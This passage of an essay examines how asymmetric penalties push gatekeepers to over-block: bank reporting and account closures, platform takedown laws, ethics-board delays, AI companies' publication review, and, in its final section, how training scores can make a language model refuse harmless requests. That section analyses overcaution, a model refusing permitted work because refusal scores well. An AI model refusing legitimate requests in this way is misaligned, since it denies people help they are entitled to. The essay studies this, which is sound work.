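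*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (2022), by dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, reached a gloomier conclusion about slightly earlier years. In 2009 Italy began to rely more on banks' own judgement of risk and less on fixed criteria. They estimated how much evidence banks wanted before reporting by comparing the number of reports in 103 provinces with the number of recorded crimes that generate money to launder, such as fraud and drug trafficking. By this measure, banks' standard of evidence fell every year from 2009 to 2012. The intelligence unit dismissed 20.7% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2009, up from 7.5% in 2008.

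However, the dismissal rate then fell to 4% in 2011, while banks kept filing more reports. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the fall to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. The system would explain why the unit processed reports faster, but it is less clear why it would make a bad report good. Their measure of banks' standards is also based on the number of reports, so it would show a decline even if banks had become better at spotting crime. Their argument holds only if recorded laundering rises as banks' standards fall, but their published regressions mostly suggest the opposite. They have no data on laundering that banks missed, and infer from their model that it decreased.

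The backlog is their best evidence of a flood of reports. The share of reports that the unit hadn't analysed rose from about 8% in 2008 to 37% in 2011, then returned to 8% in 2012 with the new system. Even good reports are of little use until someone reads them. More staff and better software can solve this problem, but not the loss of information in Takáts's model.

### Evidence from the Netherlands

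The Netherlands is the most encouraging case for lower fines. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares it with the United States after both had given banks more discretion over what to report. Suspicious activity reports from American banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports, excluding those from money transfer firms, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' 2007 reports to be truly suspicious, and money laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

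Penalties were much larger in the United States than in the Netherlands. American authorities had fined AmSouth Bank $50 million and ABN AMRO $80 million. The Dutch maximum was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for between €175 and €11,250. Unger and van Waarden also point to a wider difference in legal culture. Dutch officials tended to advise and negotiate, while American businesses expected heavy penalties and lawsuits and so preferred to be cautious. Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could cut its fines without changing much else.

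The comparison supports Takáts, but less strongly than it first appears. In 2005 the Netherlands also raised banks' reporting threshold for certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced the number of reports regardless of the fines. Dutch fines were low throughout, so they can't by themselves explain a sudden drop. The 48% is high, but there is no matching figure from before the change, and it may partly reflect the intelligence unit's ability to check reports against police and tax records. Convictions may have risen partly because money laundering became a separate offence only in 2001.

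Leaving out money transfer firms also makes a big difference. Western Union and MoneyGram had come under the reporting duty, and with such firms included the Dutch total rose, reaching 214,040 in 2007. There are good reasons to exclude them from a study of banks, but the intelligence unit still had to deal with their reports.

The quiet period did not last. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, later described a sharp rise in banks' reports as the banks worked harder to comply with the law and DNB's own powers grew. Banks had also tightened their policies on accepting and dropping customers. By 2022 DNB wanted a more risk-based approach, according to Vixio's *The Fight Against Money Laundering Needs More Focus, Acknowledges DNB* (2022).

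### Closing the account instead

Takáts's model leaves out a bank's option to turn a customer away. By closing an account, a bank avoids the cost of checks and reports and the risk of a fine, but it gives up any profit from that customer.

Banks can reply that they close many accounts because small, risky customers don't bring in enough to cover the cost of checking them, not because the banks are too cautious. Suppose an account earns a bank $150 a year before the cost of checks, and routine checks cost $20. The bank will keep it. But if the customer is a small charity that sends money to a war zone, the bank might need to spend another $100 on checks and $100 on a report. It would then lose $70 a year on the account, even if it had no fear of a fine and was sure that the charity was honest. A large company that needed the same checks might bring in thousands of dollars, so the bank would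 keep its account open.

This is a fair point, and it explains why de-risking would most affect small customers in risky lines of business. But the cost of checks depends partly on the rules and the penalties for breaking them. After the Dutch changes of 2005, banks' administrative costs fell by about 20%, or €8 million. The bank's calculation also leaves out the charity's losses. If losing the account would cost the charity $500 a year in fees and delays, closing it to save the bank $70 is wasteful and counts as over-blocking, even though the bank has done its sums correctly.

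Takáts's two remedies, lower fines and a fee for each report, would probably have opposite effects on account closures. Lower fines would reduce the risk of keeping a doubtful customer, but reporting fees would make that customer more expensive to keep. A government that used fees to reduce the number of reports could therefore end up with more closed accounts.

Once a bank closes an account, it can also no longer monitor the customer, as it could if it filed a report and kept the account open. How much this matters depends on where the customer goes next. Takáts describes money transmitters such as Western Union, whose outlets often belong to individuals or franchisees who may have more reason than a bank's branch manager to ignore suspicious transactions. He also describes informal networks such as hawala, in which brokers in different places pay out money on each other's behalf, usually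 without a proper paper trail.

A customer who moves to a licensed money transmitter can still be reported to the authorities, while one who turns to hawala may leave no record at all. Dutch money transfer firms filed 188,947 reports in 2007, and banks filed 5,900. The intelligence unit judged 22% of the firms' reports suspicious, less than half the rate for banks, though the firms also had to report every transfer above €2,000. These figures count reports rather than customers whom banks had turned away, so they don't show how much money moves when accounts close or where it goes.

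### American rule changes in 2026

American regulators have begun to relax the pressure on banks to close accounts and file reports. On 7 April 2026, two bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a final rule on "reputation risk", roughly the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. According to the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), the agencies may no longer criticise or penalise a bank on this ground, or press it to close accounts because of a customer's political or religious views or lawful business.

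The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, cited "troubling cases of debanking", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

The rule restrains examiners, but Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) points out that it doesn't compel a bank to do any particular business. The rule should help a gun shop whose bank was nervous about its examiner, but not a charity whose account loses the bank $70 a year.

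On the same day, FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities (FinCEN, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) interprets the proposal to mean that regulators should focus on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

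This is close to what Takáts recommended. A bank that no longer expects a penalty for one missed transfer has less reason to report harmless transfers or drop doubtful customers. But it may stop looking for suspicious transfers if it expects no penalty for anything short of a disaster. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether the changes would make supervision smarter or merely weaker. FinCEN's plan was still a proposal in late October 2026, so both sides were making predictions. The plan leaves the requirements for suspicious activity reports unchanged, as the consultancy K2 Integrity notes.

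Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that level. According to PYMNTS, FinCEN has clarified in new guidance that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report just because a customer's transactions add up to around $10,000, and that it need not document every decision not to file.

The change to paperwork could have some of the same effect as Takáts's fee. If a report takes an hour and a note explaining why there is no report takes 50 minutes, a bank saves only ten minutes by deciding not to report. Without the note, it saves the whole hour. Unlike a fee, the change also makes doubtful customers cheaper to keep.

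## Online platforms: liability for what stays up

Platforms often learn of a harmful post from a complaint, whereas banks have to look for suspicious customers themselves. Under notice-and-takedown, a site that unknowingly hosts a pirated film keeps its protection from damages if it removes the film promptly after a complaint. If it leaves the film up, a court can make it pay for the infringement.

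The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) set up this system in the United States in 1998, and several other countries have adopted it. Damages can reach $150,000 for each work infringed, according to *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). Someone who sends a fraudulent notice owes only the losses that others can prove, and under the U.S. Code owes them only if the sender knew the claim was false.

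Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrongful removal costs a site $5 in lost goodwill and that ignoring a valid notice carries a 1% chance of a $150,000 judgment. Ignoring a valid notice then costs the site $1,500 on average, so the site loses least by removing anything with more than about a 0.3% chance of infringing. The threshold would reach 50% only if a wrongful removal also cost the site $1,500 in goodwill.

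Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and notice senders. Most platforms said they removed material even when unsure of the claim, and four removed everything they received a notice about. One had a board to review doubtful notices, and still described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Platforms have an interest in making the law sound harsh, but those with few notices and loyal users were more willing to refuse, presumably because they risked losing those users to a rival.

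### How one article disappeared

In spring 2026 the trade publication Press Gazette published an investigation of Clickout Media, a British company that bought respected news sites and filled them with AI-written articles and gambling links. Within days, Google removed the article from its search results. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes the copyright complaint behind the removal, in which an anonymous sender using the name "US Hub" claimed that Press Gazette had copied an article in The Verge word for word. The Verge's article was about Google's crackdown on this sort of site, and anyone who opened both articles would have seen that the claim was false.

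The sender had to state that the notice was accurate and that they were authorised to act for the copyright owner, but only the statement about authorisation was under penalty of perjury. By removing the link, Google ensured that it could not owe damages. The article stayed on Press Gazette's site, where fewer people would find it. Google also had no duty to hear an objection, because the DMCA's objection procedure covers material that a site hosts for its users, not search results.

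The removal was brief. Techdirt, a long-standing critic of the DMCA, thinks Google rejects bad notices more readily than most sites do. Press Gazette could also publish a story about what happened, which most people cannot do to much effect.

A blogger whose host removed the same article could have got it back by formally objecting, but would have had to give the complainant their name, address and telephone number, and state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. Only one of the platforms and rights holders that Urban and colleagues questioned received more than a handful of objections a year. One platform described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed copyright complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to get the women's addresses. Rights holders also complained about the objections they received. One had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven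 objections, five of them from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that knew it would not sue them in those countries.

### What each law charges for a mistake

From the start of 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, required large social networks to remove illegal posts, such as incitement to hatred, after a complaint, and within 24 hours in the clearest cases. Networks faced fines of up to €50 million for systemic failure to delete illegal content, according to the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group. The law set no penalty for removing too much. The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives users a right of appeal, has since largely replaced it.

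The US Take It Down Act covers intimate pictures and videos shared without the consent of the person shown, including AI-made fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can seek up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). A platform that in good faith removes an image that reasonably appears to break the law isn't liable if the image turns out to be lawful, as WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the Act doesn't require platforms to offer an appeal to the person who posted the image and sets no penalty for bad-faith requests.

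| Law | Cost to the platform of a miss | Cost to the platform of a wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|
| DMCA | Up to $150,000 per infringed work | None if it acts in good faith, tells the user and honours a valid objection |
| NetzDG | Up to €50 million, for systemic failure | None |
| Take It Down Act | Up to $53,088 per violation | None if it acts in good faith |

The NetzDG had by far the largest maximum fine, but it probably put the least pressure on any single decision. Wrongly keeping one post up fell far short of the systemic failure that a fine required, so a network's lawyers could reject a weak complaint with little risk. Under the two American laws, leaving up a single item can be expensive.

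The Take It Down Act also gives platforms only two days to judge whether a stranger consented to a picture, which the picture rarely shows. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had raised concerns about the bill in Congress, objects that the removal duty covers potentially any intimate or sexual image, well beyond the Act's definition of abuse. EFF argues that this breadth helps people who want lawful images removed.

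### How often platforms remove lawful material

Urban and colleagues randomly sampled 1,826 of the more than 108 million copyright takedown requests that platforms had passed to Lumen, a public archive, over six months in 2013. They and a team of law students compared the work named in each request with the page the sender wanted removed. In 4.2% of requests, the two clearly did not match. For example, a British music trade body acting for the singer Usher had asked Google to remove a link to the film *The House of Usher*, and an agent for HBO's series *Girls* had targeted an episode of *New Girl*.

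A much larger share, 28.4%, was of questionable validity, most often because the notice did not properly identify the work or the offending page. Another 7.3% of all requests involved possible fair use, the American rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

A sloppy notice can still be aimed at a pirated film, and over two-thirds of the requests concerned file-sharing or file-search sites, so some press reports were wrong to treat that 28.4% as a rate of wrongful removal. The study may also have undercounted bad notices, because the researchers gave the sender the benefit of the doubt whenever the page was already gone. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample consists almost entirely of notices to Google. Urban and colleagues admit this and warn against applying the figures to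 other platforms. They also say that Google, which partly funded the study, neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication.

Google acted on 97.5% of takedown requests around the time the study came out, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Even if every request it rejected was questionable, it would still have honoured about nine in ten of the questionable ones.

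The German figures look quite different. In the first half of 2018, Facebook received 1,704 reports under the NetzDG and acted on 362 of them, or 21.2%. YouTube acted on 27.1% and Twitter on 10.8%, according to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute that drew on the companies' own reports. The Counter Extremism Project concluded that the law had not pushed platforms into removing posts before assessing them. The group knew of one clear mistake, Twitter's suspension of the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking a far-right politician, and had found no fines at that point.

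This is good evidence that platforms did not remove posts whenever someone complained, but weaker evidence that they rarely removed lawful posts, because the companies' published totals don't include the posts themselves. YouTube received more than 200,000 reports and Facebook received 1,704, a difference that probably reflects how each company set up its complaint form more than how much hatred it hosted. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* argues that the law gave companies so much freedom in how to apply it that their reports provide no factual basis for reassessing the law.

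A later study of comments that had disappeared from social media in Germany, France and Sweden seems to point the other way. According to the research team's article in Tech Policy Press, only a small percentage of the removed comments were illegal. The lawful share is usually quoted as 87.5% to 99.7%. HumanXAI (2026), a commentary site, repeats that range but cautions that it covers removals under platforms' own rules, not NetzDG complaints. Those rules forbid much that the law allows, such as spam, so a high lawful share does not show that fear of liability caused the removals.

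The German and three-country findings can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose a platform receives 100 complaints and removes 20 posts, of which five are illegal. It has rejected 80% of the complaints, yet 75% of the posts it removed were lawful. The copyright study instead measured the quality of the complaints before anyone acted on them.

The complainants differ too. Copyright notices come mostly from professional firms that target piracy sites, while anyone offended by a post could use a NetzDG form. A platform could therefore be right to accept most copyright notices and reject most NetzDG complaints. Platforms could also delete a reported post under their own rules, and the NetzDG figures would then omit a removal that the law had prompted.

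In a survey of the research, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) points out that many studies of over-removal come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. The center hoped for more data from people harmed by illegal content, including data on how often platforms fail to remove it. The Counter Extremism Project sympathizes with the people harmed, but it too had to rely on the platforms' reports.

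### What automated filters change

When senders began using programs to write millions of notices, some platforms began using programs to answer them. In the copyright data, one enforcement firm, MarkMonitor, sent 57,555 requests about file-sharing sites that had already closed. Those requests did little harm, but they suggest that nobody was checking. People also sent faulty notices. In a separate sample of requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of them, and without that person the figure was 36.8%. Joe Karaganis, who co-wrote the study, told TorrentFreak that human senders were worse on average, but that automation had made "meaningful human review difficult or impossible".

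Some platforms check every upload without waiting for a complaint. The simplest method computes a short code, or hash, from a file that the platform has already removed, and blocks any new file with the same code. This suits the Take It Down Act's duty to remove identical copies. But a hash doesn't show why somebody posted a file, so it can't separate a pirated clip from the same clip in a film review. Other filters, which look for words or learn from examples, can make the mistake that Venmo's filter made with "Persian", and users who know the filter can reword their posts to get past it.

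At this scale, even an accurate filter makes many mistakes. Suppose users upload 10 million pictures a day and one in 10,000 is abusive. A filter that catches 90% of the abusive pictures and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones will stop 900 abusive pictures and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may still be the right choice if the abuse is bad enough. But the platform has set one threshold for everybody, and when the filter blocks a breast cancer leaflet, a moderator who would have allowed it never sees it.

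The mistakes may also fall mainly on a few people. A filter that has learnt that a slur usually appears in abuse will also flag members of the insulted group who use the word about themselves or describe being called it. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless posts from nine-tenths of users and 1% from the rest, the average is only 0.19%, which hides the tenfold difference between the groups. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that strict rules can silence the minorities they are supposed to protect. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she feared people would use the Take It Down Act against trans people and against sex workers who had consented to their own pictures. These fears are reasonable, but they don't measure how often such harm occurs.

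### Why victims want removal first

When someone's intimate pictures are online, the danger is that the platform will be slow to remove them. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had been through this for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and found the platforms' reporting systems hostile and opaque. Platforms responded inconsistently and often took no meaningful action. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they are evidence that platforms don't always delete too eagerly. Before the Act, a platform that ignored such a report often faced little legal risk.

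Qiwei and colleagues also explain that speed matters so much because other people can copy an image and upload it again, so the abuse can continue long after the person who started it has gone. A platform can restore a lawful picture that it removed by mistake, but taking down an abusive one doesn't remove the copies people have already made. If a wrongful removal leaves somebody without a picture for a few days and a failure to remove an abusive image harms somebody else for life, the threshold for removal should be very low.

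I think this is the strongest argument for the 48-hour rule, but it depends on the platform putting lawful pictures back, which the Act doesn't require. Without an appeal, a sex worker can permanently lose the picture and the income from it. An appeal need not undo the protection, as long as the picture stays down during the appeal and the complainant's details stay private.

The Act's first months have mostly concerned failures to remove images. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, because they appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. The Act also makes publishing such images a crime. The first conviction came on 9 April 2026, after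 an Ohio man who had used AI pleaded guilty, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The campaign group NCOSE, which had pushed for the law, celebrated the first seizures of web domains under the Act in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026).

Companies that sell fake nudes are easy targets, and warning them reveals little about how an ordinary social network handles a doubtful request. On the day the removal duty began, Techdirt asked platforms to include their Take It Down requests in the transparency reports that many already publish. A count of requests and removals would help, but someone would also have to check a sample of the removed images to estimate how many were lawful.

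## Ethics boards and publication review: delay without appeal

The Take It Down Act gives a platform 48 hours to decide about a picture. Federal rules set no deadline for an American ethics board (IRB) to decide about a study, and the researcher can't begin until it does. At a university, a study usually goes through four steps:

1. The researcher writes a protocol, setting out whom the study will recruit, what will happen to them and what could go wrong. Consent forms and the text of any advertisements go with it.
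2. The board's staff decide how much review the study needs. Some low-risk work, such as many anonymous surveys, is exempt. One or two members can approve a study of minimal risk, meaning roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the whole board.
3. The board approves the study, refuses it or asks for changes. The researcher revises and resubmits, sometimes many times.
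4. Once the study is running, the researcher needs permission for almost any change to it.

A board that refuses a study must give its reasons and let the researcher reply, but the reply goes to the same board, and the rules require no outside appeal. Boards seldom need to refuse, because they can ask for another revision, which stops the study for as long as the revision takes. Nobody records these requests as blocks or counts the studies that researchers drop or never propose.

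Approving a harmful study can have far worse consequences for an institution than blocking a sound one. In 1998 a congressional subcommittee looked into whether boards were too overworked to protect people. As Undark recounts, it concluded that the government could suspend an institution's federally funded research for actual or potential rule violations. During a suspension, patients can't join trials or receive the treatments being tested, and researchers can't report results. Still, boards have some reason to approve studies, because many of their members do research themselves and their university wants the grants.

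### One study, many boards

When researchers send the same study to several boards, they can see how much depends on the board. A health researcher named Petersen asked 17 sites to approve a trial of incentives for doctors and medical groups. Fourteen eventually did, and all of them judged it minimal risk. But every site wanted additional submissions, and the trial could not start for more than 27 months. According to Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*, Petersen put the cost of staff time at nearly $170,000, excluding her own salary and those of the sites' lead researchers.

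Another team exchanged over 15,000 pages with nine sites about a study that only observed patients. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* concludes that this correspondence had "no discernible impact on human subjects protection", because no participant came to harm and the study's essential procedures never changed much. The lack of harm proves little, since a study of this kind would probably have hurt nobody under any board, but the fact that the procedures barely changed is better evidence.

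Some boards are quick. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 sites took an average of only 14 days to approve a study after submission. The sites had spent 45 days preparing their applications and needed another 30 days after approval to start work, so the boards accounted for about a sixth of the total time. The paper attributes the quick approvals to the nature of the study and the materials its coordinators supplied.

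Other studies found a much wider spread. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports a median of 38.5 days and a range of 0 to 139 for two trials in vulnerable patients. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports that approval took between 11 and 90 business days in a network of genomics projects, and that one related project was still waiting after seven months. The fastest approval in that network came after several years of meetings that included the board's leaders, so counting from submission can make a board look much quicker than it was.

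If boards disagree about the same study, at least some of them are probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, the philosopher David Hunter (2015) gives the example of an international study whose authors complained that a New Zealand committee was overzealous. He points out that this committee could equally have been the only one to spot the risks.

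Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 ethics panels at ten large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Yet half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, and for studies of more than minimal risk, 21% did not address ways to reduce the risk. The panels may sometimes have skipped these topics because the protocol was already sound, but it is still strange for a safety review to spend so much more effort on the consent form.

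Spellecy and May (2012) list similar complaints from researchers. Some boards demand consent forms so long that they get in the way of informed consent. Others try to improve the study's design, but if one hospital in a trial has to change its procedures, its results may no longer be comparable with those from the other hospitals. Requiring these boards to have stronger grounds for blocking a study would not fix this, because a board that concentrates on wording can delay safe studies and still miss a dangerous one.

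### Counting the lives lost to delay

Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider proposed a way to estimate how many people die because ethics rules slow down research. They multiply four numbers:

lives lost = eligible patients per month × reduction in the death rate × months of delay × increase in the share of patients treated

Whitney and Schneider's example is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. American patients had to give fully informed consent, while British doctors could tell their patients much less. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States 400. Whitney and Schneider calculated that the trial would have finished eight months earlier if the Americans had recruited as many patients a month as the British. The delay led to about 6,500 deaths, assuming 19,633 eligible American patients a month, a 5.6-percentage-point fall in the death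 rate with treatment, and a 75-percentage-point rise in the share of patients treated.

Hunter applies the same rate to the 77 days that the average application spent in review in New South Wales in 2012, and gets 2,087 lives. He then argues that such figures are badly misleading, partly because the eight months came from asking for consent, and researchers ought to get informed consent whether or not a board makes them. That is right, but a board can also insist on a far longer form than informed consent needs. The board was also not responsible for all 77 days, since applications spent 32 of them with the researchers.

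ISIS-2 was also an exceptional trial, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledge. Most trials don't discover a treatment that saves thousands of people, and delaying a trial of a useless drug doesn't cause deaths in this way.

Hunter's most important objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research, and presumably the number of lives it saves, hardly falls. This objection works best if a researcher has several equally promising projects and too little time for them all. But researchers who begin with their best idea will fill the wait with something less valuable. Working on other projects also doesn't shorten the time it takes to recruit patients and follow them for a year. And the objection doesn't apply to studies that researchers abandon altogether.

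Scott Alexander's review of Whitney's book on Astral Codex Ten gives a much larger estimate, suggesting that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Even 20,000 deaths would require three delays as deadly as that of ISIS-2, or many smaller ones. That is possible, but neither the estimate of deaths prevented nor the estimate of deaths caused is based on a count of actual deaths.

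### Researchers who conceal

An ethics board relies mostly on what researchers tell it. In *The IRB paradox* (2005), Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher argue that overzealous boards can make researchers less honest with them. Researchers who feel a board has treated them unjustly may deceive it, and the board will rarely find out.

Suppose a researcher wants to ask teenagers about drugs and expects the question to add three months to the review. She could leave it out of the application and put it back after approval. The board then couldn't require safeguards it might have wanted, such as keeping the answers anonymous or giving the teenagers a helpline number, though perhaps nobody suffers if the question is harmless. Having got away with it once, she may also be less willing to tell the board about a real danger. Her application evades the gatekeeper's judgement, as Ghorbani's made-up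 payment description did.

Koocher and Keith-Spiegel also surveyed lead researchers anonymously. According to *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), some admitted deceiving boards that they thought unjust. Their answers are good evidence that some researchers deceive boards, but don't reliably show how often. They are also weak evidence that unfairness causes the deception, because someone who has deceived a board has a reason to call it unfair. A better test would compare how often researchers deceive boards that treat them well with how often they deceive boards that treat them badly.

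If Keith-Spiegel and Koocher are right, a board could get more honest applications by explaining its decisions and giving researchers a proper hearing, even if it still turned down the same studies.

### What the boards prevent

Americans created the ethics review system because researchers had done terrible things without it. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what they had. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. Doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected cancer cells into elderly patients who did not know what the injections contained. These people could not protect themselves, and the researchers' own judgement had failed, which is a strong case for giving somebody else a veto. But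 it hardly shows that 17 boards should review a trial of incentives for doctors.

There is little evidence that boards still prevent much harm. Hunter, who defends them, says the best evidence is indirect. It comes from a study of ethics committees' decision letters, in which most of the problems identified were fairly minor. But the letters can't show whether the system deters the worst research, because a doctor who would once have tried something like the Brooklyn experiment may now never propose it.

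### The 2018 rule changes

The United States has since revised the Common Rule, its main regulation for federally funded research on people. The revision, known as the 2018 requirements, took general effect in 2019. It exempted more low-risk work, including simple behavioural experiments on consenting adults, and ended yearly reviews of many minimal-risk studies. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies at several American institutions have had to use a single board, so a study like Petersen's would normally need approval from one board instead of 17.

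It is unclear how much work the changes saved and whether they made participants any less safe. Using one board should prevent a lot of duplicated review. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* found that sending a first board's approval with later applications reduced the number of changes requested, and some boards accepted the earlier decision without looking again. But each institution must still meet its own local requirements and coordinate with an outside board, and there is no second board to catch the first one's mistakes. Someone, often the board's own staff, must also still decide whether a study is exempt. Any effect on safety would be hard to detect, because the newly exempt studies were already unlikely to hurt anyone.

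Complaints have continued. *Science Is the Thing* (2025) still calls for a better balance between boards and researchers. In March 2026 the Academic Freedom Alliance, a campaign group, described boards' "mission creep" as an "ongoing threat to academic freedom" (*AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards*, 2026). It accused boards of supervising the political implications of research as well as its risks, which a single board can do as easily as 17.

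### Review inside AI companies

Ethics boards protect the people whom researchers study, so a lot of AI research falls outside their remit even if it could harm society. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a separate panel that Stanford University set up to help researchers reduce such harms. AI companies have their own review, but a manager who holds back a paper may be protecting the public, or may only be protecting a trade secret or the company's reputation, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

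There are no systematic data on how many papers these companies delay or refuse. Most public information comes from employees, often anonymous, talking to journalists.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members before they could publish, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind today's language models. The stated concern was Google's competitive position. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse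 and work on weaknesses in rival OpenAI's models. If so, the review suppressed some of the findings outsiders would most want.

OpenAI faced a similar accusation later that year. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September after finding it hard to publish certain kinds of work. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company had to act as a responsible leader, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. At least one other member of the team also left. Losing researchers hurts a company that blocks too much, though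 probably much less than an embarrassing headline would.

By 2026 the dispute had spread to the outside evaluators whom AI companies invite to test their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors, but the same information may be needed to judge how dangerous a model is. Anthropic acknowledged that it had approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control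 over AI audits* (2026).

Employees may also censor themselves before any reviewer sees a draft. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Balesni believed that all three were fired for putting safety first. These statements don't show who is right, but the researchers feared that colleagues would now be less willing to speak openly.

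Some DeepMind staff made the same complaint about a contract clause that forbids them to disparage the company. One employee told the Washington Post that the clause was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

Reviewing a new model before release is different, because delaying a product can cost a company a lot of money. By April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro but not its safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was coming. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 lawmakers signed an open letter that August accusing the company of violating its safety commitments. The late report doesn't prove that the tests were poor.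 But a reviewer who can hold up a valuable product does not have a free veto, and is more likely to face pressure to let it through.

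## How training teaches a language model to refuse harmless requests

A language model learns when to refuse largely from the scores its answers get in training. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the scores.

### Why refusing can earn the best score

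Suppose the scores, which are invented here, work out like this:

| | The user means no harm | The user means harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | 1 | −9 |
| The model refuses | 0.9 | 1 |

A needless refusal scores nearly as well as a helpful answer because it is polite and looks safe. Suppose 2% of the people who ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix want to hurt someone. Answering everyone then scores 0.80 on average, while refusing everyone scores about 0.90. Training will therefore favour refusing, even though the other 98% have a good reason to ask.

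A needless refusal lowers the model's score by 0.1 and a miss lowers it by 10, so the model does best by refusing any request with more than about a 1% chance of harm. If a needless refusal scored 0 instead of 0.9, that threshold would rise to about 9%, and the model would do better to answer requests below it. If every refusal scored 1, the threshold would be zero.

Because the penalty for a needless refusal is small, training also does little to teach the model to tell the two groups apart. A model that could pick out the 98 harmless requests would gain only 0.1 on each.

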